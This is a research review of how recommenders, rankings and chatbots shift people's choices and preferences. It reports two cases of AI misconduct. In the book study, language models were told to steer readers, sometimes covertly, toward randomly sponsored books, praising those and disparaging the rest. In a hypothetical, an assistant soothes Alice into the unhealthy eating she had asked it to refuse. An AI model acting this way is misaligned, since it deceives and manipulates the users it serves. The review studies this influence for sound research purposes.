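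People also care about how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call these concerns preference-change preferences. A listener may want to learn to love jazz by hearing good records and reading about them, but not by having a service quietly remove everything else. Both methods might leave her with the same taste, so a test based only on the result would not distinguish them.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask her permission before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. But a film's content is much easier to know than its effect on a particular viewer. To describe that effect honestly when asking permission, the service would need the same kind of model of changing tastes that the distance calculation uses. A single thriller also changes a viewer's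 preferences very little, so it would be more useful to ask permission for a year of thrillers.

They also propose showing people the preferences the system has inferred. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals, the user can confirm or reject this. If she rejects it, the system can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

Franklin and colleagues note, however, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who loves comedies but vaguely feels he ought to watch more documentaries may be well served by comedies.

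### Second-order desires and being oneself

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, makes a similar case using the idea of authenticity. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. For Brown, authenticity depends partly on acting on desires one endorses and partly on understanding oneself well enough to know which those are.

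Brown argues that recommenders undermine the first of these by design, because they learn from behaviour. Someone may stop at an eye-catching video that she considers a waste of time, and the log won't show that she doesn't want to see more like it.

Some behaviour does reveal second-order desires. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits and kept using them into the final weeks. A service could learn about its users' second-order desires by offering similar limits on kinds of content. Someone who clicks on gossip every night but blocks it every morning gives better evidence of these desires than her clicks alone would.

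But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". This case is hard to classify with most of the tests. Her viewing might have developed differently with random recommendations, so the distance could be large. If the services had asked her beforehand what she wanted to explore, she might not have thought to mention her sexuality. Brown acknowledges this tension and warns that giving users more control could prevent such discoveries.

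People can also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves from what a recommender shows them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must be behaving like one, and cuts back contact with her relatives. But she might be seeing the content only because she lives in a part of London where many Muslims live. If so, what she later says she wants would rest partly on a mistake about why the algorithm showed it to her.

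### Limits on the size of the influence

Instead of asking whether a particular change is welcome, one could limit how much any system may change people. Kanwal and Tran propose this as one of five constraints on AI systems that affect preferences. Let Δ(t) be the gap at time t between the average preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline. A system is acceptable only if:

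sum of Δ(t) over all times t ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B limits the total influence, and δ limits the gap at any one time. The baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would have done.

In the thriller example, measuring only the viewer's liking for thrillers against her natural tastes gives gaps of 1, 2 and 3. With a budget of 10 and a limit of 2, the service would break the limit in the third month. A full version would also include her falling interest in comedies, whether or not she picked any, and its gaps could never be negative. This version therefore avoids the blind spot in the earlier distance formula, but it requires estimating her taste for things she never chooses, about which the logs contain the least information.

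The limits don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap, and two systems can reach the same gap at different speeds. The budget also counts a lasting change again in every period. A viewer who gained one point of liking for opera and kept it would use up a budget of 12 in a year, even with no further change. Because the formula compares averages, a system that made half of its users love politics and the other half hate it might appear to have changed nobody, unless someone calculated it separately for each user.

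Kanwal and Tran call their constraints meta-preferences, but the designers choose them. Kanwal and Tran leave open the numbers, the baseline and the way of measuring gaps, and say that each involves a value judgement. A cap could still be useful when nobody knows which changes are good, since it limits the damage from a mistake, but it also limits the benefit of a good teacher.

### Can approval be part of the influence?

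A recommender that can change what a person wants may also be able to change her meta-preferences, meaning what she wants to want. This could make her answer less reliable when she is asked whether a shift was unwanted, even though she seems to be the right person to decide. Ashton and Franklin concede the problem, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. A nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. They write that it is unknown how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

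Checking her meta-preferences against a further set of preferences, about what she would like to want to want, may not help, because the system might have shaped those too. Asking what she would want if she were calm, fully informed and had time to think doesn't help either, because choosing those conditions already expresses a meta-preference, as Franklin and colleagues point out. Some people, for example, feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

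An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how approval can be misleading. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries works better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. If asked then, she approves of everything the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she gave the original instruction.

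Philosophers have studied the same problem in nudging. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to reflect. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) tests this standard with the example of a man who prefers not to have children. The government nudges him to adopt, he grows to love the child, and he is glad it happened. The nudge meets the standard, but only because it changed the values he uses to judge it. Full information wouldn't change his judgment, because he isn't mistaken about anything.

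One obvious fix is to accept the nudge only if he would approve of it both before and after. That blocks the nudge to adopt, but it would also block a recommendation that led someone to an unexpected love of opera, if she would have refused it beforehand. Pettigrew doesn't think this fix is enough, and looks for a test that combines the values a person holds at different times.

Sometimes approval gives no guidance. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, observe that people facing a life-changing choice might be happy with the result whatever they chose. If a viewer would be equally content after a year of thrillers or a year of comedies, her contentment is no reason to prefer either.

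Kanwal and Tran's framework is also vulnerable to this problem, because another of its constraints requires that the person endorse what happened according to her final preferences. The limit on influence gives some protection, since a system that changed her greatly to win her approval could exceed the limit first.

The regress means that no level of preference is guaranteed to be free of influence, but people's answers can still be informative. A service could ask users what they want for themselves before they start, assign them at random to different recommenders, and ask again after a year. If their viewing had changed but these meta-preferences were the same in every group, there would be little sign that the recommender had produced their approval. If the meta-preferences also differed between groups, approval given at the end could not justify the recommender's influence. Answers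 given at the start would still reflect parents, friends, advertising and earlier feeds, but not the recommender under study.

### What each test needs and misses

| Test | What it needs | Welcome change it may reject | Unwelcome change it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initial tastes | Logs and a choice rule | Almost any new taste | A harmful taste that the user already had |
| Distance from natural tastes | Logs from varied recommenders, a choice rule and a stand-in for having none | A taste she would not have found alone | A harmful drift that would have happened anyway |
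| Limits on influence | Estimates of all her tastes, a baseline and agreed limits | A large improvement | A small harmful change |
| Asking beforehand | Her answers and a forecast of the effects | A discovery she could not have imagined | An effect that nobody forecast |
| Asking afterwards | Her answers and time to reflect | A change she misunderstands, as Farah might | A change that produced its own approval |
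| Agreement of all her possible selves | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Any change that one of them opposes | A harm that none of them would recognise |

A company can easily run log-based tests on millions of people before release, but these tests measure only how much a recommender changes people. Surveys can show what people value, but many users will ignore them. The two approaches work best together. A company could use a large distance to choose which users to ask, then check their earlier answers to see whether they had wanted to change in that direction.

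If a user said in advance that she didn't want a change, the recommender caused it, and she still objects afterwards, the change is easy to judge. If she wanted the change and is still glad of it, it is also fairly easy to judge, provided that the service was open about its methods. Alice's case is hard because her earlier and later selves disagree, and even perfect data on both would not show which of them the assistant should have served.

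## How much does being shown, or shown first, change what people choose?

Changes in what people choose are easier to measure than changes in what they want, because an experimenter can vary the display at random and count the choices. Finding out why the choices changed is harder, because one display can affect them in several ways at once. In 2021 Aridor and colleagues ran an experiment on MovieLens to find out how much of a recommendation's effect comes from attention alone.

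### Three groups of films

MovieLens recommends films but doesn't sell or stream them, so it gains nothing from steering users towards one film rather than another. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and worked down the list three at a time. They assigned the films in each three at random, one to each of these groups:

- Recommended films could appear among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page, next to the rating that the site predicted she would give them. Surveys could also ask about them.
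- Exposure-only films could appear in the surveys but not among the top picks. The surveys showed a title and a poster, and asked what rating the user expected to give the film and how sure she was.
- Control films appeared in neither place.

Asking users about a film drew their attention to it without recommending it. The three films in each set had nearly the same predicted rating, so the site's skill at picking films that people would have watched anyway can't explain a difference between the groups.

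The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months. MovieLens can't record what people watch, so the researchers inferred it in two ways. The looser measure counted a film as watched if the user rated it. The stricter one also required a sign that the user had watched it recently, such as an earlier survey in which they said they hadn't seen it.

| Measure of watching | Control films | Added by exposure | Added by recommendation |
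|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Looser | 1.2% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

By the stricter measure, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommended films. Recommendation more than doubled viewing compared with exposure alone, although users still left about 97% of the recommended films unwatched. The paper's introduction describes the 1.8-point effect of recommendation as the difference from the control group, but its regression adds that effect to the 0.2-point effect of exposure.

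Exposure accounts for a tenth of the total effect by the stricter measure and nearly half by the looser one. The stricter measure is more believable, because someone who saw a film years ago might rate it when asked about it in a survey, and the looser measure would count that old viewing as an effect of exposure.

### Did the recommendations work by informing people?

The 1.8 points may not be an information effect. A top pick stayed on the home page until the user completed her next survey, and she could open its details page with one click. So she may have seen it more often than an exposure-only film, and she could learn about it more easily. To test for an information effect directly, Aridor and colleagues compared users' answers about the same films before and after a recommendation.

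On average, the recommendations did not change the ratings people expected to give or how sure they were. But among the users who had been least sure about a film, the recommendations reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved expected ratings about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction.

These changes in belief are too small to explain much of the extra viewing. Viewing was about 1 percentage point higher for each additional star of expected rating, and it differed by 2 to 3 points between complete certainty and complete uncertainty. At those rates, even the largest shifts in belief would account for only about 0.1 of the 1.8 points of extra viewing.

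This calculation probably underestimates the role of information. The second survey could ask only about films that the user still hadn't watched, so it missed the cases in which a recommendation had persuaded her most. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Seeing a film in a survey had no such effect. Users who read more about a film changed their beliefs about it more.

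Recommendations changed beliefs most when users were unsure about a film, but they increased viewing most when users already felt sure, which is harder to explain as an effect of information. Someone who is confident that she would enjoy a film learns little from a recommendation, but she may have forgotten about the film, and seeing it on the home page would remind her.

These figures come from the 2022 version of the study. The latest version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers. The experiment provides good evidence that a recommendation affects what people choose more than a brief reminder in a survey does, but weaker evidence that changed beliefs account for most of the difference.

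*How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?* reports a randomised experiment in online retail. The results suggest that recommendations led shoppers to buy more mainly by helping them find products that were cheaper, suited their tastes better, or both. Easier navigation and seeing more information about products mattered less.

### Showing a title to the right person

If that is so, the effect of a recommendation should depend heavily on who receives it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate this for Netflix, using the viewing records of two million users and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. They compare the chance that a user watches a title Netflix has chosen to recommend to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They divide the difference into three parts:

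- Selection (51.3%) is the part that would exist without any recommendation, because Netflix picks users who already like that sort of title.
- Exposure (6.8%) is what a recommendation would add for an average user.
- Targeting (41.9%) is the further amount that a recommendation adds for the users Netflix picks.

Exposure, as the paper uses the term, is broader than attention, since it includes anything the average user infers from the recommendation. It also seems surprisingly small, given that the paper finds that recommending a title to an average user triples her chance of watching it. To see how both can be true, suppose that 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a certain title today without a recommendation, and that the overall percentages hold for this title.

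| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| User whom Netflix picks | 16 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 |

The recommendation triples the average user's chance of watching but adds only 2 viewers per 1,000. Among the users Netflix picks, it adds 14 viewers per 1,000, although their chance of watching doesn't quite double. An analyst who compared only average users who weren't shown the recommendation with picked users who were would see a thirtyfold difference and might credit all of it to the recommendation, even though about half would exist without it.

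The model also predicts that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. So most viewing doesn't depend on good recommendations, perhaps because users can search for titles or continue a series they have already started.

These estimates come from a model and assume that, once it accounts for the information Netflix's recommender has about a user, the remaining variation in what she sees is as good as random. If the recommender used something the model leaves out, the model could count selection as targeting. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly showed users more or less of certain categories. The model predicted well which titles people would switch to, with a correlation of 0.86 between predictions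 and observations. But the experiment didn't directly test how the model divides the effect into three parts. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and they avoid precise claims about how much users benefit.

In the model, moderately popular titles gain most from targeting, and a separate experiment with 8.5 million users had a similar result. Aridor, Chou and colleagues report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that better recommendations on Netflix increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, while the most obscure titles gained little.

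Counting only what people choose from the recommendation set can also miss part of the effect. Holtz's field experiment on Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found signs that personalised recommendations affected what people played in parts of the app the experiment hadn't changed.

### What a higher position does

The effect of position is hard to measure from ordinary logs, because services list first the items that people are most likely to choose. Raluca Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, avoided this problem by using data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in a random order. Hotels nearer the top got more clicks, but once a visitor clicked on a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether she booked it.

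Position can affect sales just by changing which pages people open. Suppose two hotels are equally good, but 10% of visitors click on the one at the top and 5% on the one further down. If one in ten of those who click on either hotel books it, the top hotel gets bookings from 1% of visitors and the other from 0.5%.

Ursu concludes that a high position makes a hotel easier to find but doesn't make visitors think better of it, so the ranking steers people more than it informs them. What visitors do after clicking fits this conclusion but doesn't prove it. The same pattern of clicks and bookings would appear if visitors took a high rank as a good sign when deciding what to click, then ignored it once they could read the price and reviews. Films are harder to judge in advance, so a recommendation may continue to influence people after they click.

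Position may matter less when a chatbot names a few options in a sentence. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing over the following week. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2% searched for it on Google after an assistant recommended it, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. After a neutral mention, 4.3% searched for it, compared with 2.5% in earlier weeks. The order in which the assistant named the brands made no reliable difference.

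As on MovieLens, a recommendation had more effect than a mention. But the recommendations weren't randomly assigned, and someone who asks about running watches may already be about to buy one. The researchers partly allow for this by looking at similar brands that the same answer left out. Searches for those rose by only 0.6 points, so general interest in the product is an unlikely explanation, though the user might already have been leaning towards the brand the assistant named. The study didn't observe purchases, and the researchers work for Scrunch AI, which runs the browsing panel commercially and doesn't disclose the sample sizes.

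### When other people's ratings help

To tell whether people chose better, and not just more often, an experimenter needs to know what each option is worth to each person. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) had people choose between quizzes about celebrities and fictional characters. People earned more the better they did on a quiz, so their earnings measured how well the quiz suited them. They could also decline both quizzes and take a safe payment.

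Their model describes how a rational person should combine ratings with what she already believed:

expected quality = w × (average rating) + (1 − w) × (prior expectation)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

n is the number of ratings, σ² measures how much individual ratings vary, and τ² measures how unsure she was at first. Suppose σ² and τ² are both 1 and she first expected a quality of 3. After one five-star rating, w is 0.5 and she expects 4. After four such ratings, w is 0.8 and she expects 4.6.

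The formula works well if everyone wants the same thing, so the researchers compared two markets. In the first, one quiz was easier for everyone. In the second, people under 30 tended to do better at one quiz and people over 50 at the other, and nobody between those ages took part. Participants entered one after another, in groups of 15 younger and 15 older people, and saw the ratings that earlier members of their group had left.

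In the first market, ratings raised earnings by leading more people to the easier quiz. In the second, they changed who earned more but not average earnings. Suppose, for example, that the quiz suited to a person's age group pays them $3 and the other pays $1. If everyone picks at random, both age groups earn $2 on average. If the first few participants happen to be young, the quiz that suits them gets the better ratings. If everyone then followed those ratings, the young would earn $3 and the old $1, and the average would still be $2.

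Every rating in this example is honest and accurate about the person who left it. The harm to older participants comes from averaging the ratings of people who want different things.

Bohren and colleagues then tried three changes in the second market:

- Showing each age group only its own ratings raised average earnings.
- Replacing the ratings with a personal recommendation raised them by about as much. A simple statistical model chose the quiz, based on the person's age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk.
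- Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had at least five made no difference to average earnings.

The recommendations led more people to take a quiz, but those who took the right one earned less than people who did so after seeing separate ratings from their own age group. The statistical model behind the recommendations had learned only from people who chose to take a quiz without any advice, so it had no results from those who had preferred the safe payment. Recommenders that learn from clicks similarly lack results from people who didn't click.

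Hiding early ratings was meant to keep the first few participants from determining the results for everyone else. It did not make the groups' results more alike, according to the 2026 version of the paper, although an earlier version (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reported that it did. Instead of depending on the first participants' tastes, the results depended on which quiz first reached five ratings.

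Participants knew little about the quizzes beforehand, so ratings probably mattered more than they would for a familiar product. The age groups were also unusually well separated. A film service doesn't know in advance which groups of viewers disagree, and filtering by age would do little to help people whose tastes don't depend on age.

### Books promoted by a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied recommendations that served a sponsor, unlike those in the quiz experiment, which were meant to help. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored".

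Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with two sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading language models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it got back five books, one of them sponsored. There were four versions of the chat:

- In the placement version, the sponsored book came first in a row that the participant could swipe through, with a neutral description.
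- In the persuasion version, the model also had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- The labelled version added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- In the subtle version, the model had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. If a share s of people choose one, each sponsored book is 4s/(1 − s) times as likely to be chosen as each unsponsored book. The table calls this ratio the sponsored book's advantage.

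| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Advantage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 6.3 | 17.9% |
| Chat persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 5.0 | 35.1% |
| Subtle chat persuasion | 40.7% | 2.7 | 9.5% |

The share was not significantly higher for chat placement than for search placement. The instruction to persuade made the difference, and it worked about equally well for all five language models.

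The models praised almost every sponsored book and often explained why it was just right for that reader. They gave other books short, flat descriptions or added warnings. Disparaging the other books was a better predictor of a sponsored choice than praising the sponsored one, but the models decided when to use each tactic, so this doesn't prove that the disparagement caused the choice. The models rarely made outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book.

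The software picked the sponsored books at random, so the model's enthusiasm was no guide to which book would suit the reader. A reader who understood this would have ignored it, but most people treated it as advice, which makes this a clear case of influence through unfounded beliefs. The advice may have done them little harm, since every book on the screen was a reasonable match for what they had asked for.

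### Labels, and what people noticed

In the persuasion version, only 22.3% of participants noticed that the chatbot was biased. Among those who did, detection accuracy, the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, was 80%. Accuracy counts as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

The warning and labels nearly doubled detection accuracy, but only to 35.1%, even though the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

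The labels reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that labels don't work, because the standard errors suggest the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also between groups that took part two weeks apart, in separate studies. The experiment does show that the labels didn't cancel the persuasion, since more than half of the people who had read a warning still chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

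Telling the model to be subtle made its persuasion harder to detect but less effective. It still changed far more people's choices than placement did. A company that wanted to avoid complaints might accept the lower sales.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues think this suggests the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with it would have readily taken the money.

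The test is crude, however. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book. Their decision shows whether the book was worth more than a dollar to them, but not whether they would have liked another book better, so someone persuaded to take her third favourite might well keep it.

The researchers then told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

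| Version | Change in the share who kept the book |
|---|---|
| Search placement | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | −3.2 points |
| Each of the three persuasion versions | About −5 points |

About 35% kept the book at first, so a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds once they knew how the chatbot had influenced their choice. The others still kept it. They may have come to like the book itself, or seen no reason to give up a book worth several dollars for one dollar.

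People who had seen the labels changed their minds just as often as those who hadn't, even though the labels had already identified the sponsored books. Perhaps the labels hadn't made clear that the chatbot was arguing for those books, or perhaps people were reacting to the researchers' explanation, which presented the study as one about manipulation. With chat placement, the chatbot had described every book neutrally, so the fall there suggests that some people thought less of a book just because a sponsor had put it first.

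### Why placement did so little here

On Expedia, a higher position brought more clicks. In the book experiment, placing sponsored books first on a search page had no significant effect, most likely because participants could easily consider all five or ten books shown. Position matters most when it determines whether users consider an item at all. Moving a hotel up from seventieth place shows it to people who would never have scrolled that far, but moving a book from seventh to first on a page of ten changes little for someone who reads the whole page.

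The two experiments also measured different things. Expedia's visitors had to open a hotel's page to learn much about it, and position influenced which pages they opened. The book experiment recorded only the final choice. If participants compared several descriptions before choosing, they could correct for any initial advantage the first book had. On Expedia, too, position stopped mattering once a visitor had clicked. Participants in the book experiment also had more reason than usual to be careful, because they were making a single choice in a study about choosing.

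Chance may account for some of the difference as well. The 95% confidence interval for search placement runs from 18.3% to 26.5%, or an advantage of between 0.9 and 1.4 for each sponsored book, so the data can't rule out a benefit that a bookseller would pay for. Chat placement was significantly above the 20% expected by chance. Its estimated advantage of 1.5 is large for a change that tells the reader nothing more about the book, though much smaller than the 6.3 that the same models achieved when instructed to persuade.

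## Do ranked lists change preferences or only choices?

Ranked lists change what people choose, and a predicted rating beside an item changes how people rate it and what they will pay for it. Experiments have not yet clearly shown that either changes what people value. Many measured people's answers within minutes of showing them the list or rating. Those that ran for weeks mostly measured political attitudes, which reflect both people's values and their beliefs.

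### What would show a preference shift

A convincing experiment would assign people at random to different displays, so that their tastes would otherwise have developed alike on average. It would then have to meet three conditions:

1. The researchers measure preferences away from the display, so that position, labels and predicted ratings can't affect the answers directly.
2. They measure after a delay, when reminders and passing moods have had time to fade.
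3. They account for beliefs about the items, so that they don't mistake learning for a change of taste.

Suppose a music service puts jazz at the top of the screen for half its users for three months. Those users will probably play more jazz, but perhaps only because it is listed first. If the service then asks how much they like a jazz record and shows a predicted rating of five stars beside the question, the prediction may influence their answer.

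A better test would have both groups rate jazz recordings a month after everyone had gone back to the same screen. As in the experiment proposed earlier for comedies and thrillers, they would rate items they had known well beforehand. If the jazz group gave higher ratings, position, mood and new information would all be poor explanations for the difference.

The third condition is hardest to meet in politics. A voter who has always disliked corruption may turn against a candidate permanently after learning that he took bribes. Her attitude to him, meaning her overall opinion, has changed because her beliefs about him changed.

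An experiment that fails this test can still be evidence against a preference shift. If a large experiment finds no change even in attitudes, the display probably had little effect on the preferences behind them, unless a change in beliefs offset that effect.

### How false ratings change people's own ratings

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had rated before. People mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction, but when they saw a "predicted" rating one star above or below their earlier one, their new rating tended to move towards the prediction. They could also detect systems that manipulated predictions.

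This could be an effect on memory. Someone who saw a film years ago may not remember how much she liked it, and may take the number as a hint. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) therefore had people rate television shows they had only just watched, in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* An earlier paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), gives the detailed figures. The anchoring in its title refers to a number pulling a person's judgement towards it.

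In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most also saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had made it up and set it to either 4.5 or 1.5.

| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
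| After watching | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

The second row matters most for the question of preferences. A number shown after an episode ended can't affect how much people enjoyed watching it, yet it affected ratings about as much as a number shown beforehand. The later number may have changed how people looked back on the episode, or only which rating they picked. With about 30 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two timings.

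In the third row, the researchers told people that the system was still under development and its prediction was tentative. The difference between the high and low groups was then no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable the system seems, rather than simply moving towards any number they see. But chance could explain the smaller difference, because it shrank by 0.45 stars and the standard error of that change is about 0.35.

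The second experiment used a real recommender, which chose a show for each of 197 people based on their ratings of other shows. Some people saw its true prediction of their rating, some saw that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. The table shows how far their own ratings of the show were from the true prediction.

| Prediction shown | Average distance from the true prediction |
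|---|---|
| 1.5 stars too high | +0.40 |
| Accurate | +0.13 |
| None | +0.14 |
| 1.5 stars too low | −0.12 |

An accurate prediction made no difference, so the distortion must have caused the effect. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers distorted the predictions by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. The larger the distortion, the further people's ratings moved, with no sign of a minimum needed to have an effect.

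A later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), puts the effect at about 0.35 stars for each star of distortion, which matches the result for jokes. The television experiments imply smaller effects, about 0.23 stars in the first and 0.17 in the second.

The experiments show pollution of the data about preferences, though the review calls the problem "preference pollution". Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars and the system predicts 4. If seeing the prediction raises her rating by 0.35 stars, she will give the film 3.35. The system's measured error falls from 1 star to 0.65, although its model of her taste hasn't improved. The system then trains on the inflated rating.

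These experiments meet none of the three conditions for a preference shift. People gave their ratings just after seeing the prediction, and the researchers didn't separate what people valued from what they took the prediction to mean. According to the review, researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month.

### When people have to pay

People may rate items carelessly because nothing depends on the ratings they give. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which people named a price for digital songs. In the first, the researchers assigned ratings to songs at random, and in the second, they distorted a real recommender's predictions. In both, people offered more for songs shown with higher ratings.

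In the third experiment, people had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price, which gave them less need to rely on the rating, but the effect remained. The recommendations were in stars and the offers were in cents, from 0 to 99, so people were not just copying a number.

Sources differ somewhat on how much each extra star raised offers. Adomavicius and colleagues put the increase at almost 20% in their review, while the Carlson School of Management, where some of the researchers work, reports 10% to 15%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, an article by the researchers that Low (2018) reposted, gives 12% to 17% for the first experiment. An extra star would therefore add between 5 and 10 cents to a 50-cent offer.

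Real payments make careless answers less likely, but what people offer for a song also depends on how much they expect to enjoy it. A listener who has heard a song once has to guess whether she will still enjoy it after twenty plays, and a high rating may make her more hopeful. The researchers suggest that people stop asking whether they like a song and start asking whether they should. If so, the rating affects their confidence in their own taste, which could raise their offers without making the song more enjoyable. The researchers could have tested whether the preference itself changed by asking the same people a month later, without showing the rating, what they would pay for the song.

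### Lists without numbers

In all of these experiments, people saw a number, but many services show only a list, and that seems to make a large difference. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) reports three laboratory experiments on "top-N" lists, which contain the items with the highest predicted ratings. The researchers compared lists described as top recommendations with lists that were not. Knowing that an item was a top recommendation had no detectable effect on how people rated it after trying it, whether the list was personal or based on everyone's average ratings.

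When the researchers added predicted ratings to the lists, the usual bias returned. The predicted rating seems to cause most or all of the effect, and a place on the list little or none. This is the most direct evidence on whether a recommendation set changes people's evaluations, and it suggests that a single set doesn't. It also fits the earlier finding from Expedia that a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it but not whether they booked it after clicking. But the experiments tested brief exposure in a laboratory, and a taste might take months of similar lists to develop.

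In a study of jokes that the review describes, an average of other people's ratings had about as much effect as a personalized prediction. Showing both had no more effect than showing one, which is odd if people treat each number as separate evidence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical displays biased people less than numbers did, but none of the seven designs they tried removed the bias completely.

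### Search rankings and undecided voters

A list without numbers can still change opinions by influencing what people read. Epstein and Robertson tested this in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. The first three experiments each had 102 participants in San Diego. They used the 2010 election for prime minister of Australia because the researchers wanted voters who knew little about the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott.

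1. The participants read short biographies of both candidates and said whom they would vote for.
2. They spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine with 30 results, all of them real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw the pages most favourable to Abbott first, and a third saw a balanced order.
3. They said again whom they would vote for.

Epstein and Robertson define vote manipulation power as the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the candidate favoured by the search results. It was 48% in their first experiment. In the third, they moved a page supporting the other candidate up to third place to disguise the bias. Vote manipulation power was 37% in that experiment, and no participants showed any sign of having noticed the bias.

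The fourth experiment, with 2,100 people across the United States, also found an increase of 37%. That is a percentage of the favoured candidate's initial supporters, not of all voters. If 50 people out of 100 supported the candidate beforehand, about 69 did afterwards, a net gain of 19 people.

The fifth experiment was more realistic. It took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 voters who were undecided between three well-known politicians. The increase was only about 10%. If each candidate started with a third of the voters, that would be a net change of three or four people in every 100, enough to decide a close election if a real search engine could have the same effect on undecided voters.

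In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) replicated the effect and tested warnings about the bias in experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

| Search results | Increase in support for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| Biased order, no warning | 39.0% |
| Biased order with a warning | 22.1% |
| Biased order with a more detailed warning | 13.8% |

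People who saw a warning spent more time on lower-ranked results and made more of their clicks there. The warnings therefore seem to have worked partly by changing what people read. Only an order that alternated between the candidates removed the effect completely.

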